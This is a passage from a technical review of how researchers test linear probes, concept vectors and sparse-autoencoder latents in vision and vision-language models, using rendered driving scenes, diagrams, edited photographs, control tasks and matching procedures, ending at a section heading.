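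Savietto and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned shortcuts that separate the training images but that the model itself does not use. De Senneville and colleagues also found that trained probes gave poor directions for changing answers. But in the colour experiment, the probes were trained on scenes with several objects, while the averages were taken from images of a single shape, so the difference in images may account for some of the gap.

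The similarities between vectors also correlated with the models' mistakes. In pictures of 2 to 40 shapes, the models had to say whether a particular shape, such as a purple heart, was present. Savietto and colleagues grouped the pictures by how close the target's vector was to the most similar vector among the other shapes in the picture. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. Pictures with more shapes are more likely to contain a close match, so crowding may explain part of the correlation.

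### Arrows and answers

Researchers can use diagrams to test relations as well as properties. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and asked about node A or the connection between A and B. They trained linear probes at every layer of Qwen3-VL 8B and examined the probes' accuracy at each position.

Probes could take shortcuts even when the labels were certain. In early trials, some probes were always right because they reported the colour of whatever node a patch covered, without identifying it as node A. Yoshida and colleagues added training diagrams that had no node A and labelled them "not present", so that a probe had to detect evidence of node A before reporting a colour. They also tested the probes on layouts that were not in the training data.

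The next table gives the accuracy of the model's own answers, in per cent. The flowcharts are a second, more realistic set with text in the boxes.

| Question | Chance | Simple diagrams | Flowcharts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Colour of the edge between A and B | 12.5 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| Is there an edge between A and B? | 50 | 81.2 | 53.0 |
| Direction of the edge | 50 | 53.9 | 50.0 |
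| Is there a path from A to B? | 50 | 55.9 | 50.0 |

The probes found information about a node mostly in patches near it, while information about the number of edges was spread over the whole picture, including the empty background. In the text of the question, probe accuracy rose sharply at the words that named the nodes. For edge direction and paths, the probes did better than chance, although the accuracy of the model's answers was close to chance.

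The evidence for those two relations is modest. Yoshida and colleagues count any accuracy above chance as success, and their score for each layer uses the best position in the image. With 200 test images, the sampling error around 50% is about 3.5 points, so the best of many positions would probably exceed 50% by luck. For paths, accuracy was slightly above chance across many layers of the question text, which is harder to explain by luck. But Yoshida and colleagues list both edge direction and paths among the aspects that linear probes capture poorly.

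*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Ravi Shankar Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025), a student project at ETH Zurich, got a different result for arrows. It tested Qwen3-VL-4B on pictures of two to five shapes, some joined by arrows. The model was right 92.1% of the time about where an arrow between two named shapes pointed, but only 51.2% of the time about which shapes were connected. The questions were multiple-choice with several options, so the model did poorly on connections but was not necessarily guessing. But the probes predicted connections well at all depths, and arrow direction hardly better than chance.

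A model that answers 92.1% of direction questions correctly must encode direction somewhere. Ravi Shankar Geetha and colleagues trained their probes on attention maps, averaged over attention heads, instead of embeddings. These maps record where the model draws information from, but not the information itself. A probe can therefore fail because it was trained on the wrong part of the model.

Accuracy on arrow direction also differed between the two studies. The smaller model was right 92.1% of the time and the larger one 53.9%. Both the pictures and the questions were different. One study's question named two coloured shapes and asked where the arrow pointed, while the other's asked for the direction of an edge and offered "forward" and "backward" as answers. A model could detect the arrow without being able to tell which of those words applied.

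### Driving scenes that differ in one concept

The images in a matched pair differ in one concept, whereas two random images differ in many ways at once. Theodoridis and colleagues made matched images in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the same street, a pedestrian is present or absent, a truck's left or right blinker is on, or a bicycle faces left or right. They placed the objects at distances from 5 to 50 metres and made 500 images of each version at each distance.

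For most concepts, they trained the probes on eight simulated towns, chose settings on a ninth and tested on a tenth. The table compares each model's answers with a probe on the last layer, at the position where the model produces its answer. The object was 5 metres away, or 10 metres for the side-of-the-road concept. Each cell gives the accuracy of the answers, then of the probe, in per cent.

| Concept | Ovis2.5-2B | InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
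|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 99.0 / 99.5 | 87.0 / 94.8 | 94.0 / 95.7 |
| Number of traffic barrels | 86.8 / 98.4 | 74.2 / 96.1 | 88.0 / 97.6 |
| Which blinker is on | 100.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| Side of the road | 98.0 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50.0 / 64.9 | 53.0 / 63.0 | 45.0 / 60.5 |
| Bicycle's direction | 49.0 / 84.0 | 50.0 / 79.0 | 40.0 / 75.0 |

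InternVL's result on blinkers shows the clearest gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers. Training on driving data did not close this gap in DriveFusionQA, a VLM that also got 50% of the blinker questions right, against 89.2% for the probe.

These figures depended heavily on the prompt, which listed the possible answers. When Theodoridis and colleagues left out the list and compared the probabilities of the words "left" and "right", Ovis2.5 fell from 100% to 50% on the blinkers and Qwen3-VL fell to 52%. A wrong answer can therefore arise at the last step, when the model chooses a word.

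In the image encoder, a probe on the average of all patches identified the side of the lit blinker with close to chance accuracy, because a lit blinker affects the average in much the same way on either side. Averaging the left and right parts of the image separately raised accuracy to about 92% for Ovis2.5 and 86% for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres. In the language model, the side became decodable from the ordinary average combined with the last position within one or two middle layers. There was no such jump for the direction of a pedestrian or bicycle.

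All the concepts became harder to decode with distance. Blinkers were already hard to decode at 20 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian takes up 49 by 92 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide.

### One worker in two places

A simulator needs a model of every object, so editing photographs is easier for many subjects. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, did this to find out why VLMs raise false alarms on building sites. Each of 355 pairs shows the same worker and the same excavator, with the worker close to the machine in one image and well away from it in the other.

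Both models could tell the near and far images apart to some extent. A linear probe for "near" had an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.91 on InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen gave the near image a higher hazard score than its partner in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. But Qwen called 74% of the far images hazardous, and InternVL called every image hazardous. Qwen was right about both images in only 47 of the 355 pairs.

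A third version of each scene, with no worker, helped explain the alarms. Qwen called only 11% of these scenes hazardous. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker close, so the presence of both affected Qwen's score more than the distance between them. InternVL called even the scenes without a worker hazardous, so its alarms can't depend on the worker's presence alone.

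### Keeping pairs together

The 355 pairs contain 710 images. If a researcher chose a fifth of the images at random for testing, about 80% of the test images would have their partner in the training set. For those images, the probe would be tested on the same excavator, ground and worker it was trained on.

Information about individual scenes would leak from training to test. An embedding in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 3,584 numbers, and the training set would contain 568 images, so a probe could fit details of single scenes. If the training set includes the near image of a scene with a yellow excavator and a blue fence, the probe may learn to associate the excavator and fence with "near", although neither is related to distance.

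If the test set contains another near image of that scene, recognising the fence gives the right answer and the score is too high. If each scene has exactly one near and one far image, the test image is the far one, so recognising the fence gives the wrong answer and the score may be too low. Either way, the score doesn't measure how well the probe works on new scenes.

Zhou avoids this with *pair-grouped* splits, which divide the pairs into five groups and keep both images of a pair in the same group. A probe trained on four groups predicts the labels of the fifth, and this repeats until every image has a prediction from a probe that was not trained on its scene. The split by town in the driving study is stricter, because it also keeps different pictures of the same street on the same side of the split. Error estimates should follow the same grouping, since two images of one scene provide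 less independent evidence than images of two scenes.

### Birds with a substituted attribute

*SUB* (2025) applies single-concept changes to the bird classes in CUB. Its generated images combine 33 bird classes with 45 attributes, replacing a bird's usual attribute with one its species normally lacks. A concept bottleneck model that predicts attributes from the species should miss the change.

The bottleneck models scored up to 96.7% on ordinary CUB photographs, but the best of them, a concept embedding model, detected the substituted attribute in only 45.7% of cases. This test covered the 17 attributes that *SUB* shares with the usual list of 112. Human annotators identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time and correctly left out the old one 96.8% of the time, so the generated pictures were clear enough for people.

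*SUB* compares the 45.7% with a chance level of 50%, which would be right for coin-toss guesses, but bottleneck models learn to answer "absent" most of the time because any one CUB bird lacks most attributes. A model that always answered "absent" would score 0% on the new attributes and 100% on leaving out the old ones. Models that were good at leaving out the old attribute often did badly on the new one, which suggests that some of them predicted few attributes overall. The low scores still show that high accuracy on CUB does not carry over to new combinations of attributes.

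Researchers have also built synthetic suites for other purposes, such as synCUB and synCOCO for features found without labels, and FunnyBirds for testing reliance.

### Are rendered scenes too simple?

A common objection to rendered suites is that a clean image of a few objects has little in common with a photograph. A probe might work only because the background is plain and every red object is the same shade. Simple pictures can also be hard for a model, as Shapes3d was for the labelling models that Debole and colleagues tested.

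The most direct check is to train on rendered images and test on photographs. Theodoridis and colleagues applied their probes, without further training, to street photographs from the driving dataset nuScenes. Depending on the model, the probes correctly judged whether pedestrians were present in 81.5% to 97.6% of 168 photographs. Accuracy at counting pedestrians ranged from 61.5% to 90.4%, on only 52 photographs. The researchers had no suitable photographs for blinkers or the side of the road, so the evidence that probes can decode these concepts comes only from simulated images.

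Colour vectors also transferred well from drawings to photographs. Savietto and colleagues derived the vectors from drawn shapes with a single shade per colour, then tested steering on photographs with natural shades and lighting. Vectors from average embeddings still changed the reported colour in at least 84.7% of attempts.

The probe for distance from an excavator did not transfer to unedited photographs. Zhou tested it on 140 of them, all with a worker and an excavator, and half showing a violation of the safety rule. Its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, although probes for the worker and the excavator still found them in 96.4% and 100% of the photographs. The photographs often had several workers, partly hidden people and unusual viewpoints. People had labelled them by judging whether a worker was within the machine's reach, whereas the labels of the edited pairs came from distances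 in the picture. The probe may have failed because of the new images, the new definition or both.

Making synthetic images more complex is a smaller step towards realism. Yoshida and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger nodes, seven nodes instead of five, and the flowcharts. The main patterns remained, but the model's score for telling whether an edge existed fell from 81.2% to 53.0% on the flowcharts. A score on simple diagrams can therefore overstate how well a model handles everyday ones.

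### What else an edit changes

An edit can change more than the labelled concept. The risk is smallest when a simulator re-renders the whole scene, because the rest of the scene stays fixed. Even then, a new pedestrian covers part of the background, and a probe for "pedestrian present" might respond to anything that stands in the road. Theodoridis and colleagues checked this by comparing probe directions. The directions for "pedestrian present" and "traffic barrel present" were more similar to each other than to those for other concepts, so they shared something beyond the look of one object. They were not identical, and they were much less similar in InternVL3.5.

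Editing a photograph leaves more room for error. Zhou used software to remove every worker from a photograph, fill the gaps and paste one worker back in two places. The method restricted changes to the edited areas and kept both positions at a similar height in the picture, so that the worker would seem equally far from the camera. A manual check then looked for leftover workers, cut-off figures, altered machinery and implausible positions. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed. In most of the rejected pairs the worker was too small to identify, and after repairs another 271 passed. (These counts add up to 351, four fewer than the 355 pairs in the study.)

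The scenes without a worker went through the same removal process, so traces of that process can't explain why adding a worker raised the hazard score. Traces of pasting still could, because only the near and far versions contain a pasted figure. These traces matter less when comparing near with far, because both images contain the same cutout.

Near and far images may still differ in other ways. A worker far from the excavator may stand closer to the edge of the picture, and a probe could learn that instead of the distance. One check is to ask the model about something the edit should not have changed. When asked whether a worker was visible, Qwen answered yes for 68.7% of the near images but only 54.6% of the far ones. Moving the worker therefore also changed how often the model recognised one, and part of the "near" probe's AUROC of 0.82 may come from that difference.

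## Whether an accurate probe has found the intended concept

Testing a probe on new images shows whether it has memorised its training set, but not whether it detects roads instead of cars, because new photographs of cars usually show roads too.

### How a second concept gets into the vector

Suppose that concept A adds a vector u to an image's embedding and concept B adds a vector v:

z = z₀ + a·u + b·v + noise,

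where a is 1 if the image has A and 0 if not, and b does the same for B. A share P(B | A) of the images with A also have B, so the images with A average z₀ + u + P(B | A) v. The images without A average z₀ + P(B | not A) v. If the noise averages out, the difference of means for A is

u + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] v.

Let A be "car" and B be "road", and suppose roads appear in 90% of the photographs that show cars and 10% of those that don't. If u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the vector for "car" is u + 0.8v. Its cosine with u is 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. If half of all the photographs show cars, the vector for "road" is v + 0.8u, and the cosine between the two concept vectors is 0.98. The two vectors therefore point in almost the same direction, even though the embeddings represent cars and roads in perpendicular directions.

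Accuracy does not reveal this. Along u + 0.8v, a car on a road scores 1.8, a car alone 1, a road alone 0.8, and a photograph with neither 0. The midpoint between the two group averages is 0.9, so without noise the vector classifies every photograph correctly. But the unusual photographs, those with only a car or only a road, score within 0.1 of this threshold, while the others are 0.9 away. Noise therefore causes errors mainly on the unusual photographs, which make up only a tenth of an ordinary test set.

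The formula depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on the number of images, so adding more photographs of the same kind would not help. Balancing the data would help, because the term in brackets is zero when roads are equally common with and without cars. A designer of rendered scenes can balance every property, but someone collecting photographs can balance only the labelled properties.

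Matched pairs remove the term without requiring labels for B. Both images in a pair have the same b, so subtracting one embedding from the other leaves u and some noise, whatever else the scene contains. The difference also includes side effects of the edit, such as traces of pasting. The calculation assumes that the concepts' effects on the embedding add. If a car changes the embedding differently on a road than on grass, no single u is correct for both.

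The images without the concept matter as much as those with it, because they determine P(B | not A). *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of negative images in a skin-cancer task could substantially change what a concept vector meant. For example, comparing lesions that have a certain feature with random photographs would make the vector also represent "skin". B can also be a position, so if the stripes are on the left in every training example, the vector may represent "stripes on the left".

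Nicolson and colleagues call a vector for A *entangled* with B if every image with B scores higher along it than every image without B. The vector u + 0.8v does not meet this strict definition, because an image of a car alone scores higher than an image of a road alone. A vector can therefore contain a large component of a second concept without being entangled in this sense.

### Random labels as a control

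Probes can also memorise their training labels. A linear probe on embeddings of d numbers has d + 1 adjustable values, counting the constant b. To give n training images any chosen scores y₁ to yₙ, these values must satisfy the n equations v · zᵢ + b = yᵢ. If n is at most d + 1, a solution exists for every choice of scores, except in special cases such as two identical embeddings. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane under any labelling, unless the points lie on one line. With 100 images and thousands of dimensions, a probe can fit labels assigned by coin toss as perfectly as it fits the label "car".

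In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much this capacity contributes to a probe's score. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

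| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task. Dropout, a common way to restrain such networks, did not reliably make them more selective. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

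Each word needs to keep the same random tag throughout. If every image gets its own random label, as in the shuffled-answer control that Sheta and colleagues used with VLM-Lens, accuracy on new images stays near chance however large the probe is. A closer equivalent for bird photographs would give each species a random attribute. A probe could then succeed on new photographs by recognising the species, and its score would measure the accuracy achievable through species recognition alone.

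*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their best solution is a lookup table, which makes them very different from real linguistic tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the embeddings came from a network with random weights. A low control score can therefore mean either that the probe has little capacity to memorise or that words are hard to identify from the embeddings.

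A more targeted control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to probes that predict success from a language model's internal states at different positions in a chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position preserves each position's success rate, so a control probe can learn that rate but nothing else. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. To apply the same control to a probe for "red", one could shuffle the labels among images of the same type of object. A probe that outperformed this control would have to use something beyond the type of object, though it might also use the type.

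None of the random-label controls would reveal that a probe meant to detect cars is detecting roads instead. Roads predict cars, so the probe would still easily outperform the random-label baselines.

### Probes trained without the concept

To find out how much a probe can achieve with such companions, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes that were wrong by design. They used 148 kinds of object from Broden, each present in at least 150 images and covering at least 1% of the image area, and embeddings from a late layer of ResNet-50. For a concept such as "horse", the procedure was:

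1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as showing one.
3. Train a new probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% and the false-positive probes 74%, even though the false-positive probes had no labelled example of the concept in training. Guessing gives 50%, so their gain over guessing was about three quarters of the ordinary probes' gain. The mean cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62. For comparison, the most similar vectors for two different concepts, "countertop" and "toilet", had a cosine of 0.54.

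Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it. The false positives for "building" suggested that sky was important to the probe, and those for "car" often showed roads and buildings.

The 74% is strong evidence that accuracy cannot distinguish a vector for the concept from a vector for its surroundings. The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence of how far the ordinary vectors are off target. The procedure chooses false positives that score high along the ordinary vector, and this selection alone pulls the new vector towards the ordinary one. Some of the shared features may also belong to the concept. The false positives for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals, which dogs also have. A few false positives may show the object itself, because many Broden images have no object labels.

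Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also took each ordinary vector and subtracted its component along the false-positive vector. For "car", synthetic images generated to match the corrected vector showed much less road and vegetation. But the subtraction would also remove any real features of the concept that the two vectors share.

### Scores for concept alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of score to supplement accuracy:

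- *Hard accuracy* is the accuracy after replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random images that don't contain the concept.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's output that come from inside the concept's mask.
- *Augmentation robustness* tests edits that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, adding noise, removing colour or changing the background. If an edit changes the embedding by Δz, the score is 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, averaged over images.

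They compared concept vectors from classifiers, differences of means and *segmentation probes*, which are trained so that their map of contributions has to match the concept's mask. They also tested *mixed* vectors, each the average of a classifier's vector and a segmentation probe's. Each type had two versions, one with separate weights for every position in the image and one with the same weights everywhere.

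| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Classifier, shared weights | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, shared weights | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
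| Segmentation, shared weights | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, shared weights | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to guessing. Some of the drop may come from ResNet-50 itself, because objects pasted onto random scenes look unnatural. Segmentation probes had the highest hard accuracy but were poor at ordinary detection. The mixed vector with shared weights was the best compromise. Sharing weights improved both accuracy and hard accuracy for every type of probe.

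The classifiers and segmentation probes kept improving as the number of examples grew to 250, but the difference of means did not. The formula predicts this, because adding more images of the same kind does not change the term for B.

The other two scores need a baseline. A map spread evenly over the image would get a segmentation score equal to the object's share of the area, so 0.23 is a good result only if the objects are small. Robustness is close to 1 for almost any vector. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.97 on average, because it is nearly at right angles to whatever change the edit causes. Even a vector that fits the mask may represent only part of the concept. For example, the segmentation probe for "car" responded mainly to shiny metal.

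These results come mainly from one layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so the figures may not hold for a VLM. The formula for the difference of means carries over wherever concepts add approximately, since the unwanted term comes from the labelled images. The problem of excess dimensions also carries over, because VLM embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. Hard accuracy needs only masks and a trained probe, so it can be measured for a VLM too. Sharing weights across positions corresponds to averaging a VLM's patches, which can discard left-right information, as the blinker experiments in CARLA showed.

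Those driving experiments also provide some direct evidence on VLMs, from probes trained on matched images. Theodoridis and colleagues asked the models to describe a scene while adding or subtracting a probe's vector. In selected examples, a pedestrian disappeared from the description or a left blinker became a right one, and most of the description stayed accurate, but in the pedestrian example a stop sign also became a yield sign. Steering did not work for which way a pedestrian or bicycle faced. The probes for those two concepts were also inaccurate, and the cosine similarity between their vectors was at most 0.20.

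### Why the best detector can point the wrong way

A classifier's vector can differ from the concept's direction even when no other concept occurs with it. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first number of a two-number embedding, and the brightness n of the image adds equally to both numbers:

z = (a + n, n).

The concept's direction is (1, 0). The best detector has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the brightness and leaves exactly a. Its cosine with the concept's direction is only 0.71. The difference of means gives (1, 0) if brightness is unrelated to the concept, but it is a worse detector because n remains in its score. However, (1, −1) is the wrong direction for changing an embedding as the concept would, because it also lowers the second number, which the concept never affects.

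In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether accurate probes find the intended concept by making known changes to images. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened x-rays of hands, and swapped parts of synthetic birds. They took the change in the embedding between an image with the concept and the same image without it as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's vector was. The classifier was nevertheless better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

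The error can also affect the TCAV score, the share of images for which a step along the vector raises the output for a class. Pahde and colleagues used a two-dimensional example where the output did not depend on the concept. They found that a classifier's vector gave positive or negative sensitivity depending on the angle of the noise, while the difference of means correctly gave zero.

On Broden, by contrast, the difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation score. The results probably differ because of how often concepts occur together. Pahde and colleagues introduced most of their concepts artificially, and in the bird images they chose the other parts at random, so the difference of means included little from other concepts. In Broden's photographs, objects and backgrounds are strongly related. A classifier can partly correct for that if its training set contains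 enough exceptions, such as cars away from roads.

But exceptions don't guarantee a vector free of unrelated features either. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use an unrelated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution when the training data are separable.

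Suppose the first number in an embedding represents the concept and the second represents something else. Images with the concept have the embeddings (1, 1) and (4, −1), and images without it have (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every image correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both numbers equally increases the margin to √2 ≈ 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe weights them equally. The two numbers have opposite signs in (4, −1) and (−4, 1), but these embeddings are too far from the boundary to change the result. The probe therefore puts half of its weight on the wrong feature, even though this doesn't make it more accurate.

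### Separating concepts that occur together

One remedy for concept vectors that are too similar is to push them apart. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) did this for the 40 face attributes in CelebA, where beards and neckties often occur together. They fitted all the vectors jointly, with a penalty on the squared cosine between each pair. On two image classifiers, the vectors became almost orthogonal with little loss of AUROC on average, although some concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect. A very heavy penalty made AUROC fall sharply.

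In the examples shown, adding the original "necktie" vector to a face in an image generator also added a moustache and glasses. The orthogonal vector added the tie without them. These examples are useful because orthogonality alone proves little, and it may be useful for a network to represent beards and moustaches in similar ways.

*ConceptBasis* (November 2026), by Zhou and Gerych, instead takes account of which concepts occur together. The method starts from a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and THINGS, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects. A language model that accepts images, Gemma 4, labelled every photograph for 256 concepts such as "edible" and "electronic". *Joint ridge regression* then predicts the embeddings from all the labels at once:

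B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n.

Y contains the labels of the n images and Z contains their embeddings, both with their averages subtracted. Each row of B estimates what one concept adds to the embedding when the other labelled concepts stay the same. The small number α keeps the estimates stable when concepts are rare or strongly correlated.

In the example with cars and roads, each label has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0.2. The row of YᵀZ/n for "car" is therefore 0.25u + 0.2v. Dividing this row by the variance gives u + 0.8v, the difference of means. Multiplying YᵀZ/n by the inverse of the whole covariance matrix instead makes the row for "car" equal to u, if α is zero.

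Zhou and Gerych also trained small networks, called *adapters*, that convert SigLIP 2's image and text embeddings into a new 256-dimensional space. All the adapters learned to match images with captions, and some were also trained for an additional objective. *Overlap* is the root-mean-square cosine between different concept directions. The retrieval test ranks 278 images by their total score for ten attributes of a target image and checks whether the target is in the top five. All the images were of objects absent from training.

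| Additional aim of the adapters | How the directions were found | Overlap | Ten-attribute retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Group means | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| None | Joint regression | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| Separate the group-mean directions | Group means | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| Separate the joint-regression directions (*ConceptBasis*) | Joint regression | 0.057 | 0.728 |
| Retrieve images from summed concepts | Joint regression | 0.104 | 0.822 |

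Joint regression alone reduced the overlap but hardly changed retrieval. Most of the improvement came from changing the embeddings. The result therefore shows that one can build a space with well-separated concepts on top of SigLIP 2, but SigLIP 2's own embeddings may not separate them as well. Ordinary image-caption matching was almost unaffected (0.967 against 0.968).

An overlap of 0.057 is about what 256 random directions in 256 dimensions would have (0.0625), so the retrieval result is better evidence that the directions are meaningful. Low overlap isn't necessary for good retrieval, since the adapters trained directly on retrieval did better despite having nearly twice the overlap.

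The cleaner directions were worse at detecting concepts. Across 174 concepts, the average AUROC was 0.868 for *ConceptBasis* and 0.907 for group means. A group mean can include whatever usually accompanies a concept, which helps when the test photographs contain much the same combinations as the training photographs. If edible things are usually natural, for example, a vector that includes both properties detects edible things better in ordinary images. *ConceptBasis* could do better than group means on unusual combinations, but Zhou and Gerych did not report such a test. Their method also controls only for the 256 labelled concepts. Gemma 4 supplied the labels for both training and testing, so any systematic labelling mistakes would affect both.

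They also tested SpLiCE, an earlier method that approximates a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors for words. Its AUROC on the same concepts was only 0.536. On average, the weight for a concept's own name was zero in 92.7% of the images containing that concept, and for 41 of the 174 concepts it was zero in all of them. For a picture of a tiger, SpLiCE gave weight to "tiger" and "wildlife" but none to "animal".

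The low AUROC comes almost entirely from these zeros. If a weight is above zero for 7.3% of the images with a concept and for none of the others, the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.073/2 ≈ 0.536. SpLiCE's named weights must therefore have produced almost no false positives. A positive weight for "animal" is good evidence of an animal, but a zero is very weak evidence that there is no animal, because SpLiCE may have used a more specific word instead.

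Because some concepts are hard to separate, *CHOQOLATE* (2026) groups concepts whose scores rise and fall together in CLIP-based bottleneck models and displays each group as a word cloud. Readers learn less about any single concept, but they are not led to think that the model has distinguished "animal" from "wildlife" when only their combined score is reliable.

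## Matching features found without labels to annotated concepts

Unlike linear probes, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no names. Researchers have to decide which latent, if any, stands for "striped" or "car" before they can score the SAE on a concept suite.

Often no single latent does. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe three ways in which latents and concepts can fail to line up:

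- *Splitting*: several latents share one concept. Instead of a latent for "dog", an SAE may have one for terriers, one for hounds and so on.
- *Absorption*: a general latent has gaps that specialised latents fill. A latent for "bird" may be inactive on parrots because a "parrot" latent covers them.
- *Merging*: concepts that occur together share a latent, as tennis balls and rackets might.

Training encourages absorption and merging because it rewards an SAE for reconstructing each embedding from few active latents. If the dictionary entry for "parrot" already includes what parrots share with other birds, the SAE can reconstruct a parrot image's embedding just as well with the "bird" latent inactive.

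### One latent or several

Klotz and colleagues treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector that is active on an image if its activation is above zero. In one-to-one matching, they compute each latent's F1 score against the labels for an attribute and match the attribute to the latent with the highest score. One latent can be the best match for several attributes.

Splitting makes this too strict, because each of the latents that share a concept covers only some of its images. *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit* (FBMP) therefore matches an attribute to a small group of latents:

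1. List the images that have the attribute. These are the images still to be covered.
2. Pick the latent that best matches this list.
3. Remove from the list every image on which the latent is active.
4. Combine the latents picked so far with a logical OR, so that the group is active if at least one of its latents is.
5. Compute the group's F1 against the original labels. If it has not risen, discard the last latent and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum group size, which was three in the main experiments.

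Suppose there are ten images and the attribute is present in images 1 to 6. Latent A is active on images 1, 2 and 3, latent B on 4, 5 and 7, latent C on 6, 8 and 9, and latent D on 1, 2, 3 and 8.

| Group | Active on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 0.67 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| A, B or C | 1 to 9 | 6/9 | 6/6 | 0.80 |

FBMP picks A first, which leaves images 4, 5 and 6 uncovered. B matches these best, and adding it raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.83. Adding C would lower F1, so FBMP stops at A and B. On its own, D has a higher F1 than B (0.60 against 0.44), but it covers none of the three images that A misses. Choosing the two latents with the highest individual F1 would give A and D, with a combined F1 of only 0.60.

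Such redundancy lowered scores in practice. For one SAE with 256 latents, trained on COCO photographs, Klotz and colleagues formed groups from the ten individually best latents. These groups scored 0.08 after a correction for chance, compared with 0.34 for FBMP.

For step 2, they recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 0.5,

where P is precision and R is recall. This suits the procedure because a later latent can supply images that an earlier one missed, but nothing can remove a false alarm once it is in the group.

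Combining latents with OR can recover a concept that is split across them, but not one that requires two latents to be active at once. Klotz and colleagues suggest that "yellow head" and "yellow throat" might share a latent for "yellow", with other latents representing the body part. But the group "yellow or head" would also be active on a bird with a yellow belly. An SAE could therefore represent both yellow and heads well and still get a low score for "yellow head".

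### Subtracting chance matches

Among thousands of latents, some will match an attribute by luck. Even a latent that is active on every image gets an F1 of 0.18 for an attribute present in 10% of images. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same matching on an SAE with random weights and subtract its score:

ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore − MATCHScore of the untrained SAE,

where the MATCHScore is the F1 averaged over all attributes. The correction matters most when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as they increased its size from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both datasets and with both image encoders that they tried.

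The untrained SAE still receives embeddings from a trained encoder, so its random directions capture some real information about the attributes. The corrected score therefore measures what training the SAE adds, and the correction may subtract slightly more than the effect of chance.

### Editing one attribute

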